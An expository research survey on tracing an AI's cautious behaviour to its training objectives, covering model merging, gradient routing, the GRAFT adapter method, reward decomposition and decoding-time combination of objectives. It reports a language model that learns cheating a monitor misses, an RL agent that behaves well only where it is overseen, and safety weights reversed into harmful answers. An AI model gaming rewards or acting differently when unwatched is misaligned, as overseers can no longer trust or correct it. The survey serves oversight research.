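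Two models can merge badly even when their weight changes are nearly orthogonal. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B with supervised learning. One learned to classify medical requests into four levels of harm, and the other learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests that use tricks to get around safety training. The two weight changes had a cosine similarity of 0.011. The table compares the scores of the equal average of the two models with the mean of their separate scores, which is the minimum that linear mode connectivity would require.

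| Model | Harm level correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Minimum for linear mode connectivity | 38.9% | 44.4% | 86.9% |
| Equal average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |

The averaged model failed on classification and fell slightly short on harmless requests, although both original models started from the same pretrained weights. Three other merging methods scored no higher than 12.9% on classification. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the failure to the refusal model's larger weight change, which was four to five times the size of the other model's in every layer. Weighting the two models equally therefore didn't give their objectives equal influence.

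The refusal model had also trained on far more examples. When Choudhary and colleagues matched the two datasets at about 9,000 examples each, the equal average still classified only 10.5% of requests correctly. One merging method reached 20.0%, but it refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. They didn't try unequal shares or rescale the two changes to the same size, so it's unclear whether a better balance exists.

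The merged model's accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often gave no valid harm level, as happens when a model answers with a refusal. The paper describes the low accuracy as a loss of harm recognition, but the model may still have represented harmfulness internally, as the chat models studied by Zhao and colleagues did even when they accepted harmful requests.

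Merging also changed which parts of the network mattered. Choudhary and colleagues looked for the smallest set of attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that each model needed for its task. The model made by averaging the two originals' weights equally needed eight heads that neither original needed. If an investigator traced a cautious behavior to one of these heads, checking which original relied on that head wouldn't reveal the behavior's source. The count of eight is uncertain, because other sets of heads might have worked equally well.

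According to Rame and colleagues, the shared starting point in control tasks must also include some useful training. They pretrained their humanoid for speed, with a small penalty for forceful actions, before splitting training into two runs. The merged policies then met the condition for linear mode connectivity, although joint training at equal weights did slightly better.

Rame and colleagues also found that merging worked less well when rewards conflicted strongly. For image generation, they combined two rewards for aesthetic quality with a third for avoiding unsafe images. The safety reward tended to favor lower-quality images, and joint training on all three scored higher than merging. They suggest that strongly opposed rewards push the models too far apart for averaging to work well.

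As a remedy, they propose training one model on all the rewards first, then starting the reward-specific runs from it. In an image-captioning experiment, including a jointly trained model in the average also improved the results. Both approaches lose some of the separation between objectives, because the jointly trained model's weights already combine them, and removing a reward-specific change doesn't remove the effects of joint training.

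## Can one model hold each objective's updates in separate parameters?

Separate training runs keep each objective's updates apart, but training on one objective can't build on training on the other. A developer could instead train a single model with one set of parameters for helpfulness and another for harm avoidance. The model would use both sets for every response, but training would update each set using only one scorer's scores.

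Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed the basic tool for this. In gradient routing, a mask decides which parameters each training example may change. If example $i$ has loss $L_i$, the step is

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \odot \nabla_\theta L_i$$

The mask $m_i$ has one number per weight, and $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the gradient entry by entry. A 1 lets the example change a weight and a 0 blocks it. The masks apply only to gradients, so the whole network still helps compute every output. Cloud and colleagues usually use a less strict method, which masks the signals that pass backward between layers instead of masking the weight gradients directly.

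### Localizing and removing what a network learns

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraw them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to half of those 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. A decoder that received only the half for 5 to 9 could redraw those digits, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

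Routing can also localize more than the labeled data. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the model's internal state, but "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" also became aligned with that dimension. They call this absorption and suggest that the routed region develops features that also help with related data, which leaves the rest of the network less to learn.

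Absorption helps remove knowledge when labels are incomplete. The researchers added neurons to a small story-writing model, routed updates from stories about trees and forests to them, and then deleted them. When some of those stories lacked labels, deleting the neurons removed more of the model's knowledge of the topic than leaving the labeled stories out of training. But the model also became worse at other stories.

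In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed the updates from 20 virology-related words to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the initial damage was not specific to virology. They then trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair it, and retrained it on two virology examples. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

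### A reinforcement learner with partial oversight

The reinforcement-learning experiment used a 5-by-5 grid. An agent had up to 32 steps to reach one of two randomly placed squares, Diamond or Ghost, and the researchers wanted it to go to Diamond. Each square was under oversight with a fixed probability. If the agent finished on a square without oversight, the training data recorded that it had reached Diamond or Ghost, but not which one. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only there.

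Cloud and colleagues gave the policy two small expert networks, Diamond and Ghost, and a gate that set each expert's share of the output. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching either the Diamond square or the Ghost square. When an episode with oversight ended at one of these squares, the gradient updated only that square's expert, and the gate learned to favor that expert. Other episodes updated both experts. After training, the researchers set the gate to use only the Diamond expert.

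Two ordinary policies served as baselines. One received −1 for reaching Ghost under oversight and +1 for any other finish. It learned to avoid Ghost under oversight, but without oversight it went to Ghost whenever it was closer. The other was trained only on episodes with a known outcome, and it failed to learn the best behavior when oversight was below 40%.

The routed policy did better than both at low oversight and had some success even at 1%. With 5% oversight, it performed about as well as the ordinary policies did with six times as much. At 10%, it learned three to four times faster than a policy that trained on a random tenth of the episodes with every outcome known. The latter eventually scored about 0.2 higher, because the routed agent still walked into Ghost when Ghost lay on the shortest path to Diamond.

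Routing worked reliably only with the gate. When the researchers fixed the gate at an equal mix, the experts began to specialize early in training, but on average this specialization faded, possibly because some episodes updated both experts.

This experiment separated two behaviors rather than two sources of reward, because both squares earned the same reward and the mask depended on where the agent finished.

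### Later work on language models

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) masked the weights' gradients directly. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, and routed the Spanish to parameters that they later removed. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. The remaining parameters learned as much Spanish from this unlabeled text as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabeled total. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

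Removal was hard to undo. After Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the model took 350 steps of further training to relearn the subject, compared with 50 for a model treated with a standard unlearning method.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the proposal for helpfulness and harm. Its method, GRAFT, trains two adapters with reinforcement learning, and both are active while the model generates responses. When a monitor flags a response as cheating, that response updates only a removable "forget" adapter, with the gradient doubled. Unflagged responses update both adapters. The monitor never changes the reward, so hiding cheating from it does not increase the reward.

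Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat on in three ways, but the monitor detected only one of them. When they penalized flagged responses instead of routing them, the model switched to a kind of cheating that the monitor missed and used it in about 26% of responses. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of responses during training, but in only 1.6% after the researchers removed the forget adapter, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. Without the adapter, its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

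One control shows that routing mattered. When the researchers trained both adapters on every response and then removed one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

Absorption may not explain this result. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled Spanish text mostly changed the parameters reserved for Spanish, as absorption predicts, but Ward and colleagues didn't find a strong similar pattern in exploratory tests.

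### One response, two advantages, two adapters

GRAFT has one reward and uses a monitor to select which adapter to train on a response. A version that tracks objectives would train both adapters on the same response, but each with the gradient from only one scorer.

Suppose first that each adapter is a full-size list of changes to the starting weights $\theta_0$. The policy uses the sum

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \phi_h + \phi_c$$

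where $\phi_h$ is the helpfulness adapter and $\phi_c$ is the cost adapter. After each batch, the updates are

$$\phi_h \leftarrow \phi_h + \alpha\,w_h\,\mathbb{E}[A_h\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta], \qquad \phi_c \leftarrow \phi_c + \alpha\,w_c\,\mathbb{E}[A_c\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$$

with a negative weight $w_c$ on cost. Adding the two lines gives the ordinary update on the combined advantage. With plain gradient steps, the policy therefore behaves exactly as it would after ordinary training, and each adapter holds the running total of one objective's updates. The equal-weights proof no longer applies, because the separate advantages now affect the stored parameters individually and not only through their sum.

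The table applies this to the three-history example. Each pair gives an adapter's contribution to $a$ (caution in general) and $b$ (caution in response to risk).

| History | Helpfulness adapter | Cost adapter | P(cautious), risky | After removing the cost adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.25) | (0, 0) | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| 2 | (0.25, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.679 | 0.562 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.622 | 0.500 |

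Histories 1 and 2 still produce the same behavior, but their stored weights now differ. An investigator who knows which adapter belongs to which objective can tell the two histories apart without a training log. If the developer merges both adapters into the base model before release, the weights become identical again.

To separate the objectives' updates, the training system has to compute a gradient for each scorer, as GCR-PPO does, and keep the gradients in separate parameters instead of adding them. Masks based on prompt type would not be enough. Suppose the developer sends everything learned from risky prompts to the cost adapter. In History 1, that adapter would receive the helpfulness gradient from the risky prompt and end at (0.25, 0.25), the same as in History 2. Removing the adapter would lower the probability of caution to 0.562 in both histories, so in History 1 the investigator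 would wrongly conclude that the cost model had reinforced caution.

In practice, training with separate adapters may not match ordinary training exactly, because adapters are usually much smaller than the model and can't represent every change to its weights. The KL penalty and any training on example text also need an adapter of their own, or their effects will end up in the two objectives' adapters.

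The Adam optimizer is another complication because it divides each gradient by a measure of its recent size. In the earlier example, helpfulness gave one weight a gradient of 1 and cost gave it −0.9, and ordinary training moved the weight by $\alpha$ on the first step. If each adapter has its own Adam optimizer, helpfulness moves the weight by $+\alpha$ and cost moves it by $-\alpha$, so the policy doesn't change. Adam's rescaling would also have canceled the effect of Ward and colleagues' masks on the size of the updates, so they calculated Adam's divisor from the gradients before masking. For two objectives, the developer could divide both gradients by the recent size of their sum, which restores the ordinary step.

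### What does removing an adapter measure?

Both adapters affect which responses get scored, so each adapter's gradient depends on the other. In the earlier example, cost training made clarifying questions more common, and helpfulness training then raised their rate to 90%. Removing the cost adapter at the end lowers the rate to about 27%, whereas training without a cost model from the beginning gave only 1.2%. The rate is higher after removal because the helpfulness adapter keeps the extra reinforcement it received when cost training made the questions more common.

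When adapters are trained in sequence, the first can also learn a behavior and leave the second almost nothing to learn. Suppose each objective favors caution over haste by one point. If the policy is cautious with probability $P$ and the critics are accurate, each objective's average update to the logit is proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5 but only 0.02 when $P$ is 0.98. If cost training comes first and raises $P$ from 0.5 to 0.98, the helpfulness adapter will learn little about caution. Removing the cost adapter then returns the policy to about 50%, although helpfulness training alone would have produced the same caution. If helpfulness training came first, removing the cost adapter would change almost nothing.

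*Inoculation Adapters*, published in June 2026, uses this effect on purpose. The researchers first train an adapter only on examples of an unwanted trait. They then freeze it and keep it attached to the model while they train a new adapter on data that shows both the unwanted trait and a desired one. Because the frozen adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the new adapter to learn it. Afterward, they discard the first adapter.

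In one of nine setups, the training answers were in French, encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. The new adapter learned to answer in French but didn't reliably learn the cipher. A prompt could not prevent the model from learning the cipher, because the original model couldn't use it when asked. Averaged over all nine setups, with wide confidence intervals, the basic method strongly suppressed the unwanted traits but retained less of the desired ones than inoculation prompting did.

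Although these experiments use supervised fine-tuning and keep the first adapter frozen while the other trains, they are good evidence that what one adapter learns depends on what another already does. GRAFT may show something similar in reinforcement learning. On the arithmetic puzzles, the model learned the detectable way of cheating, and the undetectable ways never became common. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model that already earns the reward by cheating in one way gains less from finding another. This effect makes removal better at preventing cheating, but it could mislead a developer who wants to know which objective would support a behavior.

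Some behavior may need both adapters, which creates the same problem as joint effects in merged models. For example, the helpfulness adapter might learn to recognize ambiguous requests, and the cost adapter might learn to ask a question when an ambiguous request is also risky. Removing either adapter then removes the whole behavior, so the test can't measure each objective's share separately. A training record would still give each objective its own number, because it adds up small changes over the course of training.

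### Keeping the model usable after removal

The helpfulness adapter is never used alone during training, so removing the cost adapter can put the model in situations it hasn't learned to handle. Cloud and colleagues discuss this risk for policies with several modules, where removing one module may leave another controlling behavior in situations where it didn't before. A drop in caution after removal could therefore reflect general damage, like the initial damage in their virology experiment.

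Ward and colleagues reduce this risk with anchor updates, which activate and train only the adapter they intend to keep. On the arithmetic puzzles, leaving these updates out made no significant difference. In tests of a smaller model in six simpler environments, leaving them out reduced performance on the intended task to near zero in two environments and below the starting model's in another.

Anchor updates would change what the removal test measures. If the helpfulness adapter sometimes trains alone, it can learn caution that the cost adapter would otherwise have supplied. The test would then come closer to showing whether the helpfulness objective alone can sustain the behavior, and would be weaker evidence of which objective reinforced it in the original run.

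### The nearest tests with several objectives

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that sends reward and cost gradients from the same responses to two separate adapters, then removes one to find the source of a behavior. The closest method found is PRISM, from Liang and colleagues' *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*. PRISM generates one set of responses and calculates a separate advantage for each reward. Each reward trains its own prefix, a short set of learned inputs that steers the model. But each reward also updates the model's shared weights, so removing a prefix would leave part of that reward's influence behind.

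Other work separates the parameters but not within a single reinforcement-learning run. *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest* (2025) gives each objective its own small set of parameters on a frozen base model and trains them on labeled example answers instead of reward and cost advantages. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) uses helpfulness and harmlessness adapters for a Gemma model, each trained in its own DPO run. On 500 new prompts, learned scorers rated each adapter about 0.6 points higher than the other on its own objective.

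Nautiyal's planted word, "QZXBT", could provide a direct test. In half the runs, the helpfulness scorer would give the bonus for the word, and in the other half, the cost scorer would lower the cost of responses containing it by an equivalent amount. Researchers would remove each adapter in turn and check whether the word disappears only when they remove the adapter of the scorer that rewarded it. As a control, they could train both adapters on the combined gradient, which should make the two removals equally effective on average.

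## What if objectives are combined only when an output is chosen?

With separate adapters, the policy still acts on the sum of both objectives' changes to the weights. A developer could instead keep each objective's scores outside the policy, generate several candidate outputs, and combine the scores only to choose among them.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to delete some old reports, and the system drafts two responses. In response A, the assistant deletes the reports at once. In response B, it first asks which reports count as old. The table shows the responses' scores and totals when $\lambda = 1$.

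| Response | Reward | Cost | Reward − cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

B scores higher, 1.3 to 0.5. Its reward is 0.4 lower than A's, but its cost is 1.2 lower. The system would choose A if it ignored cost, so a developer can see directly from the scores that B was chosen for its lower cost. The scores also show how much the choice depends on the weight on cost, since the system chooses A whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.4/1.2, or one third.

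### Agents that act on separate values

The idea comes from research on explaining what reinforcement-learning agents do. When a racing agent swerves, a single value for each action doesn't show whether it swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid a crash. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into meaningful types and had the agent learn a separate value for each type. The agent adds up these values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

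Their algorithm, drQ, moves the value of action $a$ for reward type $k$ toward

$$r_k + \gamma\,Q_k(s', a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s', a')$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward of that type, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The update for every type uses the same next action $a^+$, the one with the highest total value, so each value predicts what the agent will receive given how it actually behaves. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the separate values converge to the correct ones when the agent stores them in a table.

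An earlier method, HRA, computes the value for each reward type as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that type, which can make the explanations wrong. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood next to a treasure worth 15 points but kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. The separate values showed that this happened because the value for gold included gold the agent could still collect elsewhere if it didn't end the episode by taking the treasure. The agent never went to get that gold.

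With many reward types, a full list of differences can be hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose swerving scores 3 points better than going straight on crashes, 2 better on staying on the track, 1 better on fuel and 4 worse on progress. The first two advantages are enough to explain the choice, because 3 + 2 is more than 4.

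In a simulated spacecraft landing, these explanations showed that the agent's decisions depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, extra rewards designers add to guide learning. Even close to the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, speed and distance from the pad mattered more.

In the three-history example, an agent of this kind could distinguish History 1 from History 2. It would store a higher helpfulness value for caution on the risky prompt in History 1, and a lower cost value for it in History 2. As with separate adapters, the equal-weights proof doesn't apply.

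### Training an actor on the sum

SAC-D, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues used to diagnose their agents, also learns a separate value for each reward component. But its actions are continuous, such as how hard to fire an engine, and a separate network called the actor chooses them. SAC-D trains the actor to maximize the weighted sum of the component values plus a bonus for varied behavior.

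The drQ agent needs its separate values every time it acts, whereas SAC-D needs them only to train the actor, which would behave the same if someone deleted them afterward. Changing a component's weight can therefore change a drQ agent's choice immediately, but it changes SAC-D's behavior only through further training. In a walking task, for example, the penalty for falling seemed to discourage the agent from exploring, so MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. With this change, the agent made more forward progress early on.

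The component values can also be wrong without affecting the actor much. In the landing task, the predicted value of the crash penalty sometimes rose above zero, although a penalty can never be positive. Capping the prediction at zero made it easier to interpret but didn't change how well the policy learned.

Even accurate component values describe only the current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that if a developer changes the weights, the old values don't show what to expect once the policy has adapted. drQ has the same limit because its values are calculated as if later choices will use the original weights.

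### Combining language models one token at a time

Multi-objective decoding (MOD) trains a separate language model for each objective and combines their predictions as they write. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, choose the next token $s$ that maximizes

$$\prod_k \pi_k(s \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_k}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the model trained on objective $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. The weights add up to 1. Unlike weight interpolation, this leaves each model's parameters unchanged.

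The formula follows from the earlier result about ideal training with a KL penalty. After such training, a model's log-probabilities equal the reference model's plus a multiple of the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Adding the models' weighted log-probabilities therefore gives the best policy for the weighted reward. The method is exact for whole responses but approximate when the system chooses one token at a time.

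The next table shows a choice between a token that starts a clarifying question and one that starts an immediate deletion. Both objectives have a weight of 0.5. The last column gives each source's contribution to the log odds in favor of the question.

| Model | Probability of question | Probability of deletion | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.69 |
| Trained for helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.20 |
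| Trained for harm avoidance | 0.6 | 0.1 | +1.24 |

Each of the two trained models contributes half of its change from the starting model. The total is +0.35, so the system asks the question. Harm-avoidance training is the only source that favored asking. A developer needs the starting model to work this out, because each trained model also contains the starting model's preference for deletion.

Shi and colleagues trained three copies of Llama-2-7B with PPO for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. When the three objectives were weighted equally, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of a model made by averaging the three copies' parameters. But a model retrained on the combined reward did better at balancing harmlessness and humor.

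MOD can also combine models of different sizes if they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other on general feedback. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 on coding and 0.58 on toxicity, compared with 41.7 and 5 for the coding model alone. But with nearly equal weights, it scored 22.0 on coding, lower than any of the three models alone.

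Keeping harm avoidance in a separate model also makes it easy to reverse. When Shi and colleagues gave the safety model a negative weight, the combined system became more harmful and answered a question about how to burn down a house.

In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) compared MOD with their own decoding method on Qwen2.5-7B. MOD refused 66.6% of prompts, while the frozen base model refused 29.9%. MOD generated 8.08 tokens per second, compared with 24.5 for the base model. Their method refused less often than either but was slower, at 2.13 tokens per second, because it scored seven candidates with three adapters at every step.

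### Choosing among a frozen model's responses

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA) uses the reward and cost models of Safe RLHF to select responses instead of to train the model (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*). It leaves the base model frozen, generates 20 responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost and $\lambda$ is the weight on the cost.

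To find $\lambda$, they first generate 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and score them all. For any trial value of $\lambda$, they weight each response by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r - \lambda c}{\beta}\right)$$

and calculate the weighted average cost. This estimates the average cost of the best policy for that $\lambda$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model. The average cost never increases with $\lambda$, so a binary search can find the smallest value that meets the limit.

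Chittepu and colleagues repeat the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which takes about two minutes, and cautiously use a value near the top of the resulting range. Most of the computation comes later, when every answer requires generating 20 responses and computing two scores for each. There should be at least as many responses as in calibration, or the chosen $\lambda$ won't be suitable.

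On Llama-3.2-3B, LARA had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that left the model frozen, but Safe RLHF, which changes the model's weights, did better. LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO, which also changes the weights, and about as harmless.

These comparisons used learned scorers. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, changing $\lambda$ made almost no difference. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scorers, so Chittepu and colleagues argue that it was mostly judging overall quality. But the learned scorers came from the same line of work as LARA's training data, so both may reflect preferences that other judges don't share.

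Methods that apply the scores at every token did worse. Two of them use scorers poorly suited to unfinished text, and their responses were less helpful than the base model's. The strongest of these methods, from *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2024), trains a value function to predict the eventual reward of an unfinished response, much as a critic does. But developers need such a scorer for every objective, and *MATO* (2026) points out that these scorers take substantial resources to obtain.

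### Explaining a choice and explaining a tendency

LARA can choose only from what the base model proposes. Chittepu and colleagues varied the cost limit on Llama-3.2-3B and recalculated $\lambda$ each time.

| Cost limit | $\lambda$ | Average cost of chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | |

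Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to more than 17 lowered the average cost by only about 1 point, and no value of $\lambda$ met a cost limit of −5.

The same constraint limits what the scores can explain. Suppose the base model asks a clarifying question in 1% of its responses to a risky request. Only 18% of sets of 20 responses will contain a question, so the assistant usually won't ask one even if the scorers always prefer it. If the base model asks 99% of the time, 82% of sets will contain only questions, and in those cases the assistant will ask even if both scorers favor acting immediately. The scores then explain why it asked one question instead of another, but its tendency to ask came from the base model's earlier training.

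MOD explains somewhat more because each of its models was trained on one objective, so each model's differences from the starting model show what training on that objective changed. In the token example, these differences account for the contributions of −0.20 and +1.24, but not for the starting model's −0.69.

In LARA, the scorers don't influence the 20 candidates, so a developer with their scores can set $\lambda$ to zero and see exactly which response would have been chosen without the cost model. A developer who wants fewer clarifying questions could run this test on thousands of saved choices without generating new text. In MOD, a different token changes everything after it, so saved predictions are valid only up to the first changed choice. LARA has the same problem across turns of a conversation, because a different answer could change what the user writes next.

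The scores can still be wrong. If response B's true harm is 2.0 but it was scored as 0.3, the system still chooses B and logs a 1.2 reduction in harm. That entry correctly records why the system chose B, but it misstates the harm. The log can also mislabel the reason for a choice, because helpfulness scores may already include a penalty for harm.

The scorers' weights alone also don't show how much each objective mattered. Karmakar and colleagues found that a scorer's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much its scores vary among the candidates. With equal weights, their harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty scorers had about 52%, 39% and 9% of the influence. Rescaling the scores within each set of candidates made the three scorers equally influential. Without rescaling, a combined measure of quality, safety and honesty fell from 0.741 to 0.524.

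Chance can also affect the choice. Karmakar and colleagues choose an output at random, with better odds for candidates that score higher. At their published settings, a candidate 1.5 standard deviations above average on both parts of the final score is only about 1.7 times as likely to be chosen as an average one, before a small adjustment for uncertainty. A complete explanation of a particular output would have to include the random draw.

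### Training on the chosen responses

Generating 20 responses for every answer takes a lot of compute, so a developer might train a new model to imitate the chosen responses. This process, called distillation, merges the objectives again. The training example for the request to delete old reports would contain response B but none of the four scores.

If A's reward had been 0.5, B's 1.3, and both costs zero, B would have won on helpfulness alone, and the training example would have been the same. Two sets of scorers that always choose the same winner therefore produce the same training data. With the same starting weights and random draws, they also produce the same model. Distillation also loses the size of the combined advantage, because B becomes the same example whether it wins by 0.8 or by 0.01.

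Saving the candidates and scores would preserve a record of why each training response was chosen. On a new prompt, however, the distilled model writes a single response with no scored alternatives. The developer could also run the original system on that prompt, but its scores would explain only the original system's choice.
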